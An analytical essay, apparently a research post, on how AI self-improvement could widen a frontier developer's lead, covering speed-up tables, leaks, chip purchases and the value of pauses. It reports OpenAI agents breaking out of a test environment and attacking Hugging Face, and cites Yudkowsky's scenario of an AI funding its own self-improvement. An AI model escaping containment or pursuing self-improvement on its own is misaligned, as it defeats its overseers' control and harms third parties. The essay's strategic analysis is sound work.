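The table gives an example of how self-improvement could affect a lead. Suppose a rival is four months behind when the leader builds a system that triples the pace of the leader's research. The rival continues at the old pace until it has an equally good system, and then it triples its pace too. The table measures progress in months of work at the old pace, starting from the leader's position when it speeds up.

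| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

The rival needs four months to reach the point where the leader sped up. By then, the leader has made as much progress as it used to make in a year. The rival then speeds up by the same amount, so the gap stops growing. The rival is still four months behind. In month 8, for example, it reaches the level the leader reached in month 4. But both now make three times as much progress in four months as they did before, so the gap in capability is three times as wide.

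A study that measured only the lag would miss this change. As long as the rival follows the same path four months later, the gap equals the lag multiplied by the speed-up. If the leader's pace doubled again when it reached 12 in the table, the gap would grow to 24 while the lag stayed at four months.

A tripling would probably not be decisive. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap would grow from about 5 points to 14. Open-weight models were 8 points behind the best closed models in early 2026, and many people still found them useful. The larger speed-ups that some researchers consider possible would have a much greater effect:

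| Speed-up | Gap with a four-month lag, at the old pace |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1 year |
| 8-fold (Davidson and Houlden's median initial speed-up) | 2.7 years |
| 30-fold | 10 years |
| 90-fold | 30 years |

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used similar reasoning to argue that even a gradual takeoff could leave one project in control. He thought a lead of 3 years could be enough if AI sped up technological progress 10-fold, or 0.3 years if it sped up progress 100-fold. Either lead would be equivalent to 30 years at the ordinary pace, which he believed had historically given some states a decisive advantage over others. He later wrote that his original argument "made a big mistake", so it doesn't establish that a gradual takeoff would have this result. The multiplication is still right, but it assumes that the rival gets nothing from the leader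 and that both can keep up their new pace.

### What could widen or narrow the gap

The size of the lead depends heavily on whether the leader sells access to its new system. If the rival could rent the system immediately and get the full benefit, both would triple their pace at once. The rival would still be four months behind as measured by the old pace, but it could now cover that distance in 1.3 months. If the leader kept the system to itself for two months first, the gap would grow to eight months at the old pace, or 2.7 months at the new one. In practice, a rival would probably gain less from renting, since the leader could limit its use or charge a high price.

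Leaks can narrow the gap, but faster progress makes them less valuable. A researcher who spends three months between leaving the leader and starting work at a rival arrives with knowledge that is three months out of date. If progress is three times as fast, she has missed what would once have been nine months of progress. Automation could also mean that fewer people know how the latest methods work. But a thief could copy weights or code much faster than a person can change jobs. Kokotajlo says his argument fails if leaks speed up tenfold or more.

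A leader that earns more than its rivals can buy more chips. In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI finding work so profitable that the earnings from half its rented computers could cover the rent on all of them, leaving the other half free for self-improvement. A much smaller advantage would also widen the lead. If extra chips made the leader 10 percent faster than the rival from month 4, the gap would grow from 12 to 15.6 over the following year, and the lag would grow from 4 months to 4.7.

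The first developer may not have the most money, however. Google can use income from its other businesses to buy far more chips than most of its rivals can, and investors may prefer to fund a promising follower. A leader that withholds its best model from rivals also gives up some of the income it would use to buy chips.

A ceiling on gains would eventually close the gap. If neither company could get beyond 30 in the table, the leader would reach that limit in month 10 and the rival in month 14. If progress instead slowed to its old pace, the gap would shrink to four again. A temporary gap could still matter if the leader used it to gain lasting control over something, such as the supply of chips.

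### What a pause would buy

The first developer might want to pause before using its system to build a more capable one. How much time this would gain depends on how rivals make progress. If the leader paused for a year and kept its newest system private, a rival four months behind would have nothing new to learn from it.

If the rival relies on its own research, it matches the leader after four months and can then go further, so the remaining eight months of the pause gain no more time. If half the rival's progress had come from the leader's models and methods, it moves at half its former speed and takes eight months to catch up. If it can only copy, it never passes the leader, and the pause gains the full year.

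The largest developers do much of their own research and have recently matched one another's models within weeks or months, so a pause by one of them would probably delay progress by no more than that. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all paused, the delay should be at least six months, because the next developers would be perhaps six months behind and would have less to distil. But some of these next developers are Chinese, and an agreement among American companies wouldn't bind them.

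In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause in AI development on the condition that several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that in February the company had dropped a stricter promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone".

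Kaplan's statement is too strong, because a company that stops at least can't cause an accident with a system it didn't train. If it is in the lead, it also gives everyone else a few months to prepare. There are commercial reasons to be cautious about Anthropic's offer. The company had filed to sell shares to the public a week earlier, and Nolan thinks its competitors are unlikely to agree to a pause. Unless they agree, Anthropic gives up little by supporting one.

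OpenAI, by contrast, paused some training of its latest models without waiting for anyone else, after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kahn reports that the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra within weeks of the attack. A partial pause like this can be worthwhile even if every competitor carries on, because it is meant to correct faults in the company's own systems. A pause meant to delay a dangerous capability everywhere works only until someone else develops it.

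Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for a wider slowdown. In September he wrote that no developer had solved alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions) and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer". He wants auditors, governments and international bodies to enforce shared safety standards. But he thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to build defences.

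The case for defences also depends on rivals catching up. A leader with a four-month lead in hacking could use the time to find and repair flaws in widely used software before a rival could exploit them. Self-improvement wouldn't lengthen those four months, as the worked example shows, but faster AI systems could make more repairs in that time. *The free world must prevail* argues that every month of lead matters for safety and that a tight race is the most dangerous situation. A leader that moves its chips from training to defence for four months loses its whole lead, just as it would if it stopped all work, but it repairs flaws in the meantime.
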